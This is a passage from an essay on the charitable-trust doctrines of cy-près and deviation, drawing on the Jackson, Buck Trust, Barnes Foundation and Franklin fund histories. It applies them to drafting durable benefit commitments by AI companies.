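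Many American judges did not distinguish between the two powers and rejected both. By 1860, courts in ten of the fifteen states that had considered cy-près had rejected it, according to Lopez. Gray distinguished them. He thought that the royal power could not exist in a republic where no government had ever confiscated gifts to unpopular religions, but that the judges' power was simply part of supervising trusts. Other states gradually accepted the doctrine, and twenty-seven jurisdictions first applied it after 1900.

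The capture in *Da Costa* was entirely lawful. Gray's judgment rules out such capture for illegal gifts but may leave it possible for vague ones. He wrote that if anyone in Massachusetts could direct a gift to charity at large with no trustee, it would be the legislature. A company that dedicates money to "humanity" without appointing a trustee may therefore be letting the legislature decide how to use it.

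### The steps of the rule

Gray's judgment gives a court four things to decide.

A court's ability to redirect a charitable gift depends heavily on whether the gift took effect before its purpose failed. In one English case, a man left money to continue *The Voice of Humanity*, an animal protection magazine that had already stopped appearing when he made his will. The court let the gift lapse, although the judge added that he would have found a similar use for the money if the magazine had closed later. Most AI benefit commitments face the same problem until the company hands over the money. If somebody cured a disease before the windfall promised for it arrived, there might be no charitable property for a court to redirect, and the company would keep the money. The company could reduce this risk by handing over shares now, or by giving a charity an enforceable right to the later payments,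 which is itself property that trustees can hold.

Gray set a strict test for whether a purpose has failed. If trustees can still follow the founder's directions, a court may not change them on grounds of "policy or convenience", however much good the money might do elsewhere. People who wanted to spend California's Buck Trust more widely ran into this rule in the 1980s.

*Whether the founder had a general charitable intention.* A founder may have cared only about one institution. Gray discussed an English case in which a legacy to a particular orphan school went back into the estate when the school closed, though he doubted that the decision was consistent with others. Islamic endowment law avoided much of this inquiry by sending the income of a failed gift to the poor. Under the English and American approach, if the founder's intention was too specific, the money can return to the founder's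 side, which for a corporate founder would mean its shareholders. The company would then gain if the purpose failed, and it might be able to help cause the failure.

It is often a matter of opinion which workable purpose is closest to the original, as Jackson's trustees found. Schools for freed people continued the education in his first gift and served the group he had wanted to help, while a suffrage campaign would have continued his methods and his politics.

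### Deviation

A court can also change how trustees run a trust without changing its purpose. This is called deviation, and it does not require proof of a general charitable intention. If a company gave shares to a trust for displaced workers and forbade the trustees to sell the shares, a court could lift the ban when the company began to collapse. The workers would still be the beneficiaries. Moving the money to medical research would require cy-près.

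Deviation and cy-près can be hard to tell apart. Gray recounted an earlier Massachusetts case about a fund for prizes for discoveries in heat and light, which its donor had limited to work published in America in the previous two years. When the terms became impracticable, Chief Justice Shaw allowed the trustees to invest the fund differently, which looks like deviation, and to spend surplus income on books, equipment and experiments, which looks more like cy-près. Lopez found that courts have often confused the doctrines, and that some judges in states without cy-près reached the same results by calling them deviation. The distinction also mattered in the long dispute over the Barnes Foundation's art collection.

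The safest course for a drafter is to say which terms state the purpose and which are only means to it. If a commitment requires trustees to pay people in cash, a judge in 2060 may not be able to tell whether the founder believed in cash itself or thought it was the best way to help the poor in 2026.

### The current tests

The *Uniform Trust Code* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2000) is a model statute that American states can adopt with or without changes. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* is a summary of trust law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow the Restatement, though it is not itself law. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), also a model statute, covers money that charities hold for their own use, such as a university's endowment. The table compares all three with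 the Charities Act 2011.

| Test | When the purpose may change | What the new purpose must be | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code, section 413 | It becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful | Consistent with the founder's charitable purposes | A court |
| Restatement (Third), section 67 | It is unlawful, impossible or impracticable, or spending all the money on it would be wasteful | A reasonable approximation of the original | A court |
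| UPMIFA, section 6, small funds | As in the Code, if the fund is worth under $25,000 and is more than 20 years old | Consistent with the purposes in the gift document | The charity, 60 days after notifying the attorney general |
| Charities Act 2011, sections 62 and 67 | Among other occasions, trustees have fulfilled it, someone else provides for it, or it is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money | Chosen by weighing the spirit of the gift, closeness to the old purpose and present usefulness | The High Court or the Charity Commission |

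"Wasteful" is the newest of the American grounds for cy-près, and the Restatements of 1935 and 1959 did not include it. *Restricted Charitable Gifts Public Benefit Public Voice*, by a law professor at the University of Oregon, distinguishes it from impossibility. The purpose of finding a cure becomes impossible once researchers have found it, but a purpose may be wasteful if the endowment has grown so much that it produces far more income than the purpose needs. A fund that holds shares in AI companies is quite likely to end up with such a surplus. Under the Restatement, the court would move only the surplus to a similar purpose, so a trust for translators would keep what translators could use.

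The Restatement's commentary limits the word, however, so that a merely better use of the money is not enough. The English test is looser, because it can be met when a purpose is still possible but has stopped being a suitable and effective use of the property. Until 1960, England also required impossibility or impracticability, despite decades of pressure from Victorian reformers.

American courts traditionally made whoever asked for cy-près prove that the founder had a general charitable intention. Under section 413, courts presume it, and anyone who wants the money back has to prove otherwise. The Code's drafters explained that most founders would rather see their money go to another charity, and that courts usually found a general intention anyway. Similarly, under English law, the founder's family cannot recover money that has already gone to charity when the purpose later fails, so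 general intention matters only for gifts that fail at the outset.

Lopez objects that the presumption favours the public too heavily over the founder, and proposes that courts presume a specific intention instead. More requests for cy-près would then fail, but he argues that more charities would benefit overall and that litigation would cost less. He may be right about individuals, who can reasonably want their families to have money that a charity no longer needs. His argument is weaker for an AI company that has gained goodwill by announcing a gift to the public, because the company would keep that goodwill after the public lost the money.

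A founder can still specify a different result, but only for a limited time. Under the Code, a clause that sends the money to private hands when the purpose fails works only if the trust is less than 21 years old or the money returns to a founder who is "still living". A company that created a trust in 2026 could therefore direct a failed gift to its shareholders until 2047. After that, the company might try to recover the money for itself by arguing that a corporation is still living as long as it exists. The drafters were probably thinking of people, and the safest choice is a clause barring the money from ever returning to the company.

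The choice of state matters too. Vermont Statutes Online's *Cy pres* follows the model wording, and Massachusetts, where *Jackson* was decided, adopted its version of the Code in 2012, according to *Massachusetts Uniform Trust Code and Comments*. The committee that adapted the Code for Kansas struck out section 413 and kept the state's older law, under which a court must find that the founder showed a general charitable intent.

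UPMIFA's small-fund rule will not help an AI benefit fund directly. The OpenAI Foundation's assets are more than six million times the model limit, and even the higher limits in some states are far too low. But the rule's procedure could be useful for minor changes in a large fund. The charity decides, the attorney general has sixty days to object, and nobody has to pay for a lawsuit unless the two disagree.

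### Who may apply, and what counts as evidence

Under the Code, the founder, a co-trustee, the attorney general or anyone with a special interest in the charity may ask a court to apply cy-près. A company that founded a charity may know its purpose best, but it may also want the court to replace an expensive obligation with a convenient one. In England, trustees usually apply to the Charity Commission, which can approve a new purpose without a court hearing. Trustees there must by law seek a new purpose when the old one has failed.

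The attorney general matters most when everyone else in court has a private interest, but his record in Jackson was mixed. He became a party only because the court ordered it, and then submitted the case without argument. He was more active later, approving the master's plan and suing the trustees who had not carried it out.

Judges look first at the founder's own words and read the document as a whole. The House of Lords had approved this method in Betton's case, and Gray used Jackson's gift to fugitives to help interpret his gift for changing opinion. Gray also gave weight to the lack of an end date and the wish for a permanent organisation. He did not hold his guess about what Jackson would privately have enjoyed against the gift, and the trustees' belief about what Jackson would have wanted could not override the court's order. The founder's particular wishes still matter under the Code,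 and Magallanes finds in *Beyond Donor Intent* that courts still rely on them when they apply cy-près.

Evidence from outside the document has a clearer role when someone argues that the founder made a mistake at the start. Under the Code, a court may correct even unambiguous wording if clear and convincing evidence shows that a mistake of fact or law affected both the founder's intention and the terms. Jackson left a will and a few angry sentences about Massachusetts, but the founders of an AI company will leave thousands of emails, interviews and blog posts, many of them inconsistent, and lawyers on both sides in 2060 will be able to quote them. A paragraph in the trust document explaining why the founders chose the purpose, and which reason mattered most, would give the judge better evidence.

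## The Buck Trust and the Barnes Foundation: too much money and too little

Two American disputes tested how far courts will depart from a founder's clear instructions when circumstances change. Beryl Buck left oil shares for charity in one wealthy California county, and they became so valuable that her trustee wanted to spend some of the money elsewhere. Albert Barnes left an art collection with strict rules about how to keep it, and the institution bound by them ran short of money.

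### Beryl Buck's oil shares

Beryl Buck and her husband Leonard lived for many years in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. They had no children. Leonard had inherited stock in Belridge Oil, which his father helped found. Beryl died in 1975, more than twenty years after Leonard. Her will put most of her estate in trust for "providing care for the needy in Marin County" and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. She chose the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation that served Marin and four other counties, to decide who received the money. A community foundation is a charity that manages gifts from many donors to benefit one area.

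*The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998) puts the bequest at $7.6 million, about what her 69,156 shares would have sold for on the market. According to Dale's *The Buck Trust* (1987), the tax authorities accepted a higher value of about $170 a share, or $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought Belridge for $3,665 a share, which made the trust's holding worth $253 million, almost 22 times the tax valuation.

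By the early 1980s the trust was producing about $30 million a year, or roughly $130 for each resident of Marin, the second-richest county in the United States. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, this was about as much as the county government spent on mental health, social services and welfare. Marin had 7% of the Bay Area's population, yet the Foundation spent three times as much there as in its other four counties combined. Over five years it gave away more than $134 million in Marin, mostly for ordinary needs such as health, housing and education. It also gave $20,000 to a homeowners' association to hire a professional swimming coach for a members-only pool.

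### The petition to spend elsewhere

The Foundation, like most community foundations, had a *variance power*, a clause in its governing documents that let its distribution committee change a donor's purpose without going to court. The committee had to agree unanimously, but in January 1984 it voted four to two in favour of changing the restriction, with one abstention. The Foundation then asked a court to apply cy-près. Buck's lawyer and neighbour, John Cook, later testified that he had not known about the variance power and would not have recommended the Foundation if he had.

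The petition proposed spending only in Marin for three more years, then giving an unspecified part of the income to the other four counties. The Foundation argued that the size of the trust, Marin's wealth and the greater needs nearby made it "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient" to obey the will. It did not claim that Marin had run out of needs, which its own records would have contradicted. A year earlier its director had written that worthwhile applications from Marin far exceeded the trust's income. A consultant had also advised it that no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs.

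The trial began in February 1986. Judge Homer Thompson refused to hear evidence about needs in the other counties, so the Foundation had to try to prove that its money did too little good in Marin. Its staff had to criticise grants they had made and praised. The charities that had received the grants were furious, and many that had been reluctant to attack the Foundation now wanted the court to remove it as trustee.

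California's attorney general had raised the possibility of "charitable surplus or saturation in Marin County" in 1980, but opposed the petition at trial. Staff denied that the office had changed its position, though Dale reports that most observers thought it had.

In July 1986, after nearly six months of trial, the Foundation withdrew its petition and agreed to resign as trustee. The trust paid the lawyers on all sides more than $12 million, slightly above the tax authorities' valuation of all Buck's shares when she died.

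A group of would-be beneficiaries from outside Marin had joined the case and refused to settle, so Thompson still had to decide it. He rejected the change on 15 August 1986 because the Foundation had not shown that spending the money in Marin was illegal, impossible or impracticable. He wrote that "neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy constitutes impracticability" (quoted in Tait 2015, *The Secret Economy of Charitable Giving*). He also found that Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin however much it was worth, and that the Foundation had known how valuable the trust was when it accepted the job.

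Nobody appealed, which Dale finds puzzling because the Foundation's lawyers had recognised early on that higher courts might be more receptive than a trial judge. The best-known American ruling against the efficiency argument is therefore a trial court decision, which other courts do not have to follow.

### What replaced the Foundation

In January 1987, a new charity, the Marin Community Foundation, took over the trust, which was then worth about $450 million. The court also appointed an official called a special master. The foundation's *Our History* reports that the trust is now worth over $1 billion, after more than $1 billion in grants.

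Thompson also found a way to help people outside Marin without changing the will. Buck had required her trustees to spend the money in Marin but had not required everyone who benefited to live there. In 1987, the Los Angeles Times article *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund* described 21 proposals competing for money by how much they would do for "all humankind". The court chose a centre for research on ageing, an institute on alcohol and drug problems, and an educational institute. All three would be in Marin, but a discovery about ageing made there could help old people anywhere.

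This was possible only because Buck's wording was loose. If she had written "for residents of Marin County", the judge would have had much less discretion. A drafter who wants to honour a local promise without confining a fortune's benefits to local people could therefore restrict where the trustees spend the money and leave open who may benefit. A drafter who fears that trustees will keep only a nominal presence in the place would be safer restricting who may benefit instead.

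### Albert Barnes's gallery

Barnes grew up poor in Philadelphia and made a fortune from Argyrol, an antiseptic that doctors used to prevent blindness in newborn babies. He spent much of it on paintings by Renoir, Cézanne, Matisse and others, often before the art world took them seriously. In 1922 he created the Barnes Foundation in the Philadelphia suburb of Lower Merion, with a $6 million endowment. Its purpose was to advance education and the appreciation of fine art, and he regarded it as a school rather than a museum.

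Barnes tried to settle everything in advance. After his death, trustees could not sell or lend a painting, hold society parties in the gallery, or even move a picture to a different spot on the wall. He gave Lincoln University, a historically Black university, the right to nominate four of the five trustees. He also specified that the document containing these rules "shall never be amended in any manner whatsoever". He died in a car accident in 1951, and lawsuits began within six months.

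The foundation's money ran out gradually, which Goldman, in *Just What the Doctor Ordered?*, blames on Barnes's investment restrictions and the cost of constant litigation. The attorney general had forced the gallery to open to the public in 1961, but the rules and local zoning limited it to 400 visitors a day on three days a week, according to Eisenstein, in *Keeping Charity in Charitable Trust Law*. In 2002 the director predicted an annual deficit of more than $2 million. The collection was worth between $6.5 billion and $30 billion, according to JURIST's *Judge authorizes major art collection move to downtown Philadelphia* (2004), but Barnes had forbidden the trustees to sell any of it.

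Two Philadelphia charities, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Lenfest Foundation, offered $80 million and promised to help raise the total to $150 million if the collection moved to central Philadelphia and the board grew from five trustees to fifteen. Under the original offer, Lincoln would still have nominated four trustees and so would have lost its majority. The Annenberg Foundation later joined the funders.

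### The attorney general and the 2004 rulings

The trustees asked the Montgomery County Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts, to allow the changes. In January 2004 Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger board under the doctrine of deviation, because he regarded the number of trustees as an administrative matter. He would not approve the move without proof that it was the least drastic change that would save the institution. He told the trustees to find out whether they could raise $50 million by selling art not on display in the gallery, or a country estate Barnes had left. According to Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*, he thought Barnes's wishes might have to take priority over the ethical objections to selling art.

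Ott was angry with Pennsylvania's attorney general. Only that office had the legal authority to demand information about alternatives to the move, but it had declared its support for the move before the hearings started. Ott wrote that the office "merely sat as second chair to counsel for The Foundation" and left him to ask how the move would be paid for. The court let some students argue against the plan but did not make them full parties, so they could not appeal.

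Goldman, who openly wanted the collection to come to Philadelphia, thinks this imbalance is common. Courts tend to assume that trustees speak for the founder, even when the trustees never met the founder and have their own plans. If the attorney general agrees with them, nobody is left to argue the other side. This is a serious weakness in any AI commitment that relies on a state official to prevent capture. The official may sincerely believe that the new plan is good for the state, as a new museum in Philadelphia plainly was.

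Ott held six more days of hearings in September and approved the move in December. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reported that he doubted selling assets alone would save the institution. He still doubted that the trustees could meet their fundraising targets, and remarked that they had recently insisted they would never seek to move to Philadelphia. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move* (2008) reported that when opponents and the county government asked Ott to reconsider, he ruled that neither had the right to bring the case.

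The gallery opened in Philadelphia in 2012. The architects closely copied the old rooms, and the staff hung the paintings in their old arrangements. Critics disagreed about whether the new gallery kept the spirit of the old one.

That summer the former director, Kimberly Camp, wrote that the Barnes had had a cash surplus and no debt when it filed its petition, and that "bankruptcy was not the reason we filed". Associated Press (2012) noted that she had told the court in 2003, "we don't have any money". Both statements may be true, because an institution can have cash in one year and still expect to lose $2 million in each of the next ten. But a court asked to break a founder's rules to prevent a collapse needs to know how close the collapse is, and in this case nobody with full legal standing had a reason to find out.

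The new site was expensive too. The Los Angeles Times' *The Barnes Museum's move to Philadelphia — and possibly oblivion* (2011) calculated that with a $50 million endowment, the museum would need gifts of $7.2 million a year, about 60% of its $12 million annual budget. The museum has survived, so the headline was too pessimistic, but the calculation shows that the move made the museum depend on donors instead of its endowment.

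The move looked necessary largely because of the funders' conditions. If the funders had offered $150 million for a gallery in Merion, the financial case for moving would have disappeared. Ott could not order them to do that, so he had to compare the move with what the trustees could do without the money. If a charity is poor enough, an outsider with enough money can therefore buy a change that the founder prohibited.

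Barnes could have made the move harder to approve by ranking his rules. He banned selling, lending and moving the art in equally firm terms, so when the money ran out Judge Ott had to choose which ban mattered most. An instruction to sell the undisplayed works before moving the displayed ones would have given him better guidance than the declaration that nothing could ever change. An AI fund might similarly specify whether its trustees should first cut spending, sell shares or accept a new donor's terms.

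Both founders named a place, but the courts treated the places differently. The court treated Marin as part of the purpose of Buck's gift, so changing it required cy-près. Ott treated Merion as a means of teaching people about art, so the looser test for deviation applied. The distinction is reasonable, but Barnes might not have accepted it. He had spent years choosing where each picture hung, and for most of his life he had fought with the kind of wealthy Philadelphians who were now rescuing his school.

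### Whether inefficiency should be enough

Richard Posner, an American judge who applied economics to law, argued that obeying founders and using resources well often don't conflict. A rational founder knows that nobody can foresee the future, so we can presume the founder would accept a rule allowing a court to change the terms when unforeseen events defeat the purpose. A court that insists on the exact words in such a case wastes the money and frustrates the founder it claims to obey. Magallanes similarly argues that a restriction can become so inefficient over time that following it is no longer rational.

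This reasoning fits Barnes fairly well. He wanted to teach people about art, and his school could not do that if it went bankrupt. The reasoning is harder to apply to Buck. She wanted to help people in Marin, and her money was still doing so. A clinic in Marin that treated poor patients would have served her purpose even if the same clinic in Oakland could have treated twice as many. To call the Marin clinic wasteful, a judge would have to measure it against the needs of the whole region, which she had not set out to serve.

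Opponents of an efficiency test say that it would let courts rewrite every gift. Comparing a gift's purpose with greater needs elsewhere has no obvious stopping point. If the poor of Oakland had a stronger claim to the money than the people of Marin, the poor of Bangladesh had a stronger claim still. The San Francisco Foundation's petition was limited to its own territory, and it is hard to see a principled reason for that limit. Under the same test, a judge could close an opera company to fund vaccines, or move a scholarship from a rich university to a poor one. Trustees would also have an incentive to find their current duties inefficient, since they would usually gain more freedom if the court agreed.

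Many people also fear that donors would give less. In 1987, Dale knew of no data on this and suggested looking at England, which had loosened its rules in 1960. Charities behaved as if donors cared. A few months after the Buck ruling, a group of American community foundations advertised in the *New York Times Book Review* that a gift would live on "always carrying out the purpose you originally established". They did not mention the variance power. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* (2005) predicted that the Barnes ruling would affect how donors protect their wishes.

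Strict rules also have drawbacks. *Time to Sever the Dead Hand* (Leslie, 2013) recounts how Fisk University in Nashville eventually struggled to pay the $131,000 a year it cost to keep and display 101 works that the painter Georgia O'Keeffe had given it in 1949. Fisk then spent six years in court before a judge let it share the collection with a richer museum in another state. Leslie argues that cy-près itself makes such long cases almost inevitable. But a test as vague as "inefficient" might produce even more of them, because almost any charity could be accused of inefficiency.

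Eisenstein and Tait offer a different reason for weakening the founder's control, one that doesn't depend on guessing what the founder would have wanted. The public gives charitable founders tax relief, lets their trusts last forever and pays officials to enforce them. Tait adds that founders enjoy status and personal satisfaction while they are alive. Since founders have already benefited well, the public can fairly expect more say as time passes. The argument is especially strong for a company, which may get a tax deduction as well as goodwill soon after it announces a gift. But it only supports giving the public a voice, and a judge would still need another basis for deciding where the money should go.

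Lawmakers chose a compromise. Tait traces the "wasteful" ground in the newer American cy-près tests to dissatisfaction with the Buck case. That ground probably would not have changed the result, since the Foundation had never claimed that Marin could not use the money. It better fits the gift of the chocolate maker Milton Hershey, who endowed a boarding school that by 2000 had 1,163 pupils and almost $800 million in accumulated income. *Living Will*, a review in the Washington Examiner, makes the same distinction, noting that Marin still has plenty of applicants but that a court could use some of Hershey's money to open smaller schools in inner cities.

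Unspent income is a fairly objective sign that a fund has outgrown its purpose, so a drafter could use it as a trigger for review. But trustees could easily avoid the trigger by spending more on the same people, for example by building the pupils a grander school or hiring a swimming coach. A limit on spending per beneficiary would make that harder, provided it rose with the cost of living.

### When a gift grows by a factor its author never imagined

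John Simon, a Yale law professor who supported the San Francisco Foundation, called Buck's problem "posthumous surprise". He observed that most foundations match the breadth of their work to the size of their funds, so leaving a few million dollars to one county was normal but leaving a quarter of a billion was extraordinary. He asked whether Buck would have wanted to be the exception.

Her lawyer thought so. The Bucks had believed that Belridge was worth far more than its market price and had told him not to sell until the price rose. They may not have imagined a price of $3,665, but they expected growth and kept the restriction in all five wills that Beryl signed. Dale suggested, half joking, that future donors could add "I really mean it!" or a sentence saying that the restriction applied whatever the gift was worth.

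The San Francisco Foundation now avoids the problem by selling donated shares immediately whenever it can. If the trustees had sold Buck's shares at the 1975 tax valuation, nobody would have fought over the money, but charities in Marin would have missed about $240 million. An AI fund that holds its founder's shares, as the OpenAI Foundation does, also has to choose whether to sell them or keep them.

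Suppose a company gave $50 million of its shares to retrain workers in one city, and the trustees spent 5% of the fund each year, starting with $2.5 million. If the shares rose as much as Buck's did, the fund would be worth about $1.1 billion four years later and the annual budget would be $54 million, perhaps more than the city could use well. The terms could say that once spending reached a set amount per displaced worker, the rest would go to workers in the surrounding region, and then to workers in other countries. The trustees would then not need to prove to a judge that the founder hadn't expected the fund to grow so much.

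They might not succeed if they tried. Thompson held Buck to her words partly because he believed she had meant them however much her trust was worth, and the founders of AI companies will have a harder time than she would have had claiming that they never expected such growth. They have told investors for years that their technology could transform the world economy, and a court could reasonably conclude that they wrote their promises with that in mind.

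## Benjamin Franklin's two-hundred-year loan funds

Benjamin Franklin set two dates on which his instructions could be reconsidered, 100 and 200 years after his gift began, whereas Beryl Buck's will set none. He also gave almost the same instructions to two cities, so we can compare how each carried them out.

Franklin trained as a printer and opened his own shop with money that two friends lent him. In June 1789, ten months before he died, he added a codicil to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he made his fortune. *Franklin's Will* asked both cities to lend the money at 5% a year to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship there. Each borrower needed two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan. He could borrow between £15 and £60, and had to repay a tenth of the principal each year with interest. The managers would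 lend these repayments to new applicants.

### The arithmetic

At 5% a year, with the interest reinvested, £1,000 grows to £131,501 in a century, according to *The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923). Franklin rounded this to £131,000. He wanted each city to spend £100,000 of it on public works, such as bridges, aqueducts and baths, and to go on lending the other £31,000 for a second century. Using Franklin's rounded figure, that £31,000 would grow to £4,061,000. The city would then receive £1,061,000 and the state government £3 million. Franklin did not say what either should do with the money, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

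The forecast could come true only if every pound was always on loan, every borrower repaid and the managers worked for nothing. Even a small shortfall in the annual return makes a large difference over a century. £1,000 grows to about £131,500 at 5% a year, but to only £50,500 at 4% and £19,200 at 3%.

The plan also required the number of borrowers to grow as fast as the money. Even if everyone had borrowed the maximum of £60, yearly repayments would have reduced the average debt to about £35 at any one time. Boston would have needed roughly 3,700 borrowers at once by the end of the first century and more than 110,000 by the end of the second. Its fund made 255 loans in the first 45 years. Franklin expected a surplus and allowed neighbouring towns to borrow it, but he left the £60 limit fixed. The money would almost certainly have outgrown its purpose even if apprenticeship had survived.

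According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960), Franklin's executors paid Boston its £1,000 as $4,444.44. The table converts his forecasts at that rate.

| | Franklin's forecast | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After about 45 years | $40,000 | $24,326 | $23,627, if every debtor paid |
| After about 100 years | $582,000 | $391,000 | About $100,000 |
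| At the end | $18 million | $4.6 million | About $2 million |

### Why the lending stopped

Demand was strong at first. In May 1791, twenty-two tradesmen in fourteen trades applied to the Boston fund, according to Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia During the First Hundred*. But as factories spread, fewer young men served apprenticeships or planned to open their own shops. The managers relaxed the rules so that an applicant could simply be a mechanic, but borrowers did not return. By 1836 less than 6% of Boston's money was on loan, and by 1866 less than 1%. The managers made their last loan to a tradesman in about 1886, more than a century before the trust was due to end.

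Franklin's system of sureties made the decline worse. William Minot, the Boston fund's treasurer, reported in 1836 that sureties had repaid at least 50 of the previous 91 loans in whole or in part. Anyone who stood surety for a young tradesman therefore had a better than even chance of having to pay. By then the fund was making about one loan a year.

Boston's managers deposited the idle money with the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company, where it earned about 5⅓%, more than Franklin allowed them to charge borrowers. Every loan therefore cost the fund income and exposed it to default, which gave managers who wanted to reach Franklin's target a good reason not to lend to the people he wanted to help.

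Philadelphia had the opposite problem. Its money stayed with borrowers, mostly because they had not paid it back. A committee of the city's Common Council found in 1837 that 112 people still held loans, and that 19 of them had never paid anything, in some cases for as long as 34 years. Fifty-eight bonds, possibly including some of those 19, might have been too old to enforce in court. The committee called full recovery "hopeless". It thought the $16,192 borrowers had repaid over the previous ten years was a safer guide to the fund's value, not counting whatever the city could collect by suing.

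### How far management explains the gap

Boston's fund grew by about 5.2% a year between 1836 and 1891. At that rate, Philadelphia's $16,192 would have grown to about $240,000 by 1890, instead of about $100,000. So roughly half the gap between the cities at the first division came from debts that Philadelphia had failed to collect before 1837, and the rest arose later. HistoryNet reports that Philadelphia's officials diverted large sums from the fund to pay public debt.

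The two funds started with the same sum, and their terms were written in nearly the same words, so management probably explains most of this difference. But Franklin himself had chosen different managers. He put Boston's fund under the selectmen, the elected officials who ran the town, together with the ministers of three churches, and Philadelphia's under the city corporation alone.

The decision to deposit the money with an insurance company seems to have mattered more to Boston's success than "keeping the politicians out", the explanation given by a Boston banker quoted in *The Tale of Two Trusts* (Carosa, 2017). Elected aldermen took over from the selectmen in 1822 and helped to run the fund for the rest of the century, but the deposit left them little investing to do.

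Philadelphia's fund did better in the second century, growing by nearly 5% a year between 1907 and 1990, while Boston's grew by about 4% a year between 1894 and 1991. Boston's fund was about five times as large as Philadelphia's in the early 1950s but only a little more than twice as large at the end. Carosa again blames politicians, noting that a private fund in Buffalo grew by 285% in the 1950s while Boston's grew by 75%. But the Buffalo fund's managers had no major restrictions on what they could buy, so the comparison is weak evidence that politicians were to blame.

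Boston's poor growth after 1960 may also be partly the result of returning to something like Franklin's original plan. By 1991 three-quarters of the fund was on loan again, and Nealon (1993) reported that the recent borrowers had been medical students. High inflation hurts lenders who collect fixed repayments, and American consumer prices more than quadrupled between 1959 and 1991, while the fund slightly less than tripled.

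Success can also be measured by how well each city followed Franklin's wishes, not only by the size of its fund. The historian Michael Meyer argued on KALW radio (2022) that Philadelphia did much better at this than Boston. Philadelphia kept lending to tradespeople and gradually widened its rules to let women borrow and to count nursing and dentistry as trades. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) is harsher and concludes that managers in both cities failed to keep the money on loan. Franklin had asked for both loans and growth without saying which mattered more. When the two conflicted, Boston's managers could neglect the loans and still cite the balance as evidence that they were following his instructions.

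An AI company could create the same conflict by giving shares to a fund that must both help displaced workers and grow for future generations. If the shares rose quickly, trustees would give up growth with every grant they made.

### The first division

In the autumn of 1890, several of Franklin's descendants went to court in both cities to claim the money. They argued that the trusts tied up property for too long, that a fund charging interest was not a charity, and that no apprentices were left to help. In a report from the time, available in Utah Digital Newspapers, the writer remarked that the apprenticeship system had died out but the Franklin family had not, "except as to public spirit".

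The heirs lost, though not always on the main question of whether the money could lawfully accumulate for so long. In *Franklin's Estate* (1892), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania left that question open. It held that a city had no power to act as trustee for private individuals, so the heirs could not make Philadelphia account to them as their trustee. Boston had decided in 1882 to use its share to pay for a new park named after Franklin, but the heirs' suit held up the money for so long that the city had to pay for the park from other funds.

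The managers also had to decide how much to hand over. Franklin had written that each city should spend £100,000, about $444,000, but Boston's whole fund was worth less than that. Following his words literally would have given the city everything and left nothing for the second century. The managers instead treated his figures as proportions and paid the city 100/131 of the balance, about $329,300, in January 1894. Philadelphia later paid out a similar share, giving $133,076 of its $172,350 to the Franklin Institute, a centre for scientific education. Drafters can avoid this problem by using percentages from the start.

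Boston's managers wanted to build a trade school to replace the vanished apprenticeships. When they chose a site in 1895, the city treasurer questioned their right to spend the money, and the dispute lasted until 1904. The judges decided in *City of Boston v. Doyle* that the aldermen had never been lawful managers, though they had run the fund for 81 years. Franklin had named the selectmen as managers without saying who should replace them, and Boston had abolished that office when it became a city in 1822. The court appointed nine new managers to serve with the ministers.

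The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie then agreed to match the money, and the school opened in September 1908, seventeen years after the fund's first century ended. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* gives the cost of the building and its equipment as $438,528.80.

### What the end date did

People tried to claim the second century's money long before it was due. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature passed a law to give Boston's fund to the school immediately if the Supreme Judicial Court agreed. The school needed money, and a state commission argued that America needed more technicians to compete with the Soviet Union after Sputnik.

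The court refused in 1960. The school's managers had argued that Franklin's only purpose was to make loans, which were now impossible. The judges said he had also intended to make large gifts to later generations, and that this could still be achieved even if the lending had "ceased all usefulness". They suggested that the managers find another charitable use for the income in the meantime. A second bill, in 1977, would have given the money to Boston University. The judges advised that this would be unconstitutional, because the legislature would in effect be applying cy-près itself.

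The trust ended on 30 June 1991, and the school went back to court to argue that the 1958 law now entitled it to the money. Its president said that staff had spent 34 years thinking "This is our endowment". The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected the claim in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993) and awarded the money to the city and the state. The judges reasoned that Franklin had meant the governments of 1991 to choose how to spend it, so a choice made in 1958 did not count.

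The school got the money anyway. According to *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, the legislature passed a new law in its favour after the ruling, and the governor signed it. This time lawmakers made the choice that Franklin had left to them, and a technical school for students from mostly poor families was reasonably close to what he had wanted.

Philadelphia's politicians first planned to spend the city's $520,000 on promoting tourism. After a public outcry, a panel recommended helping young people study trades and applied sciences instead. Stewart reports that proposals for Pennsylvania's share, about $1.5 million, included reducing government deficits and building cheap housing. The money eventually went to the Franklin Institute and several community foundations, at least one of which funds scholarships in technical education.

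The end date let people alive in 1990 choose a new purpose without having to prove that the old one had failed, as cy-près would have required. Judges also treated Franklin's promise to give the money to someone at the end as a reason to protect the fund when others tried to take it early.

But the date did not help the loans. When the school's managers asked to end the trust because nobody could borrow, the judges kept it going for another thirty years because of the promised gifts. The date also did not keep politics out of the final decision. Franklin had made governments the final recipients and set no limits on how they could use the money, so little except public opinion prevented Philadelphia from spending its share on tourism.

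Franklin could have kept his open-ended choice at the end and also let a court rewrite the loan terms whenever less than a tenth of the money had been on loan for five years. In Boston, that clause would have taken effect by 1841, more than a century before the managers asked a court to end the trust because the loans had become impossible.

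## England's old endowments and the debate over dead-hand control

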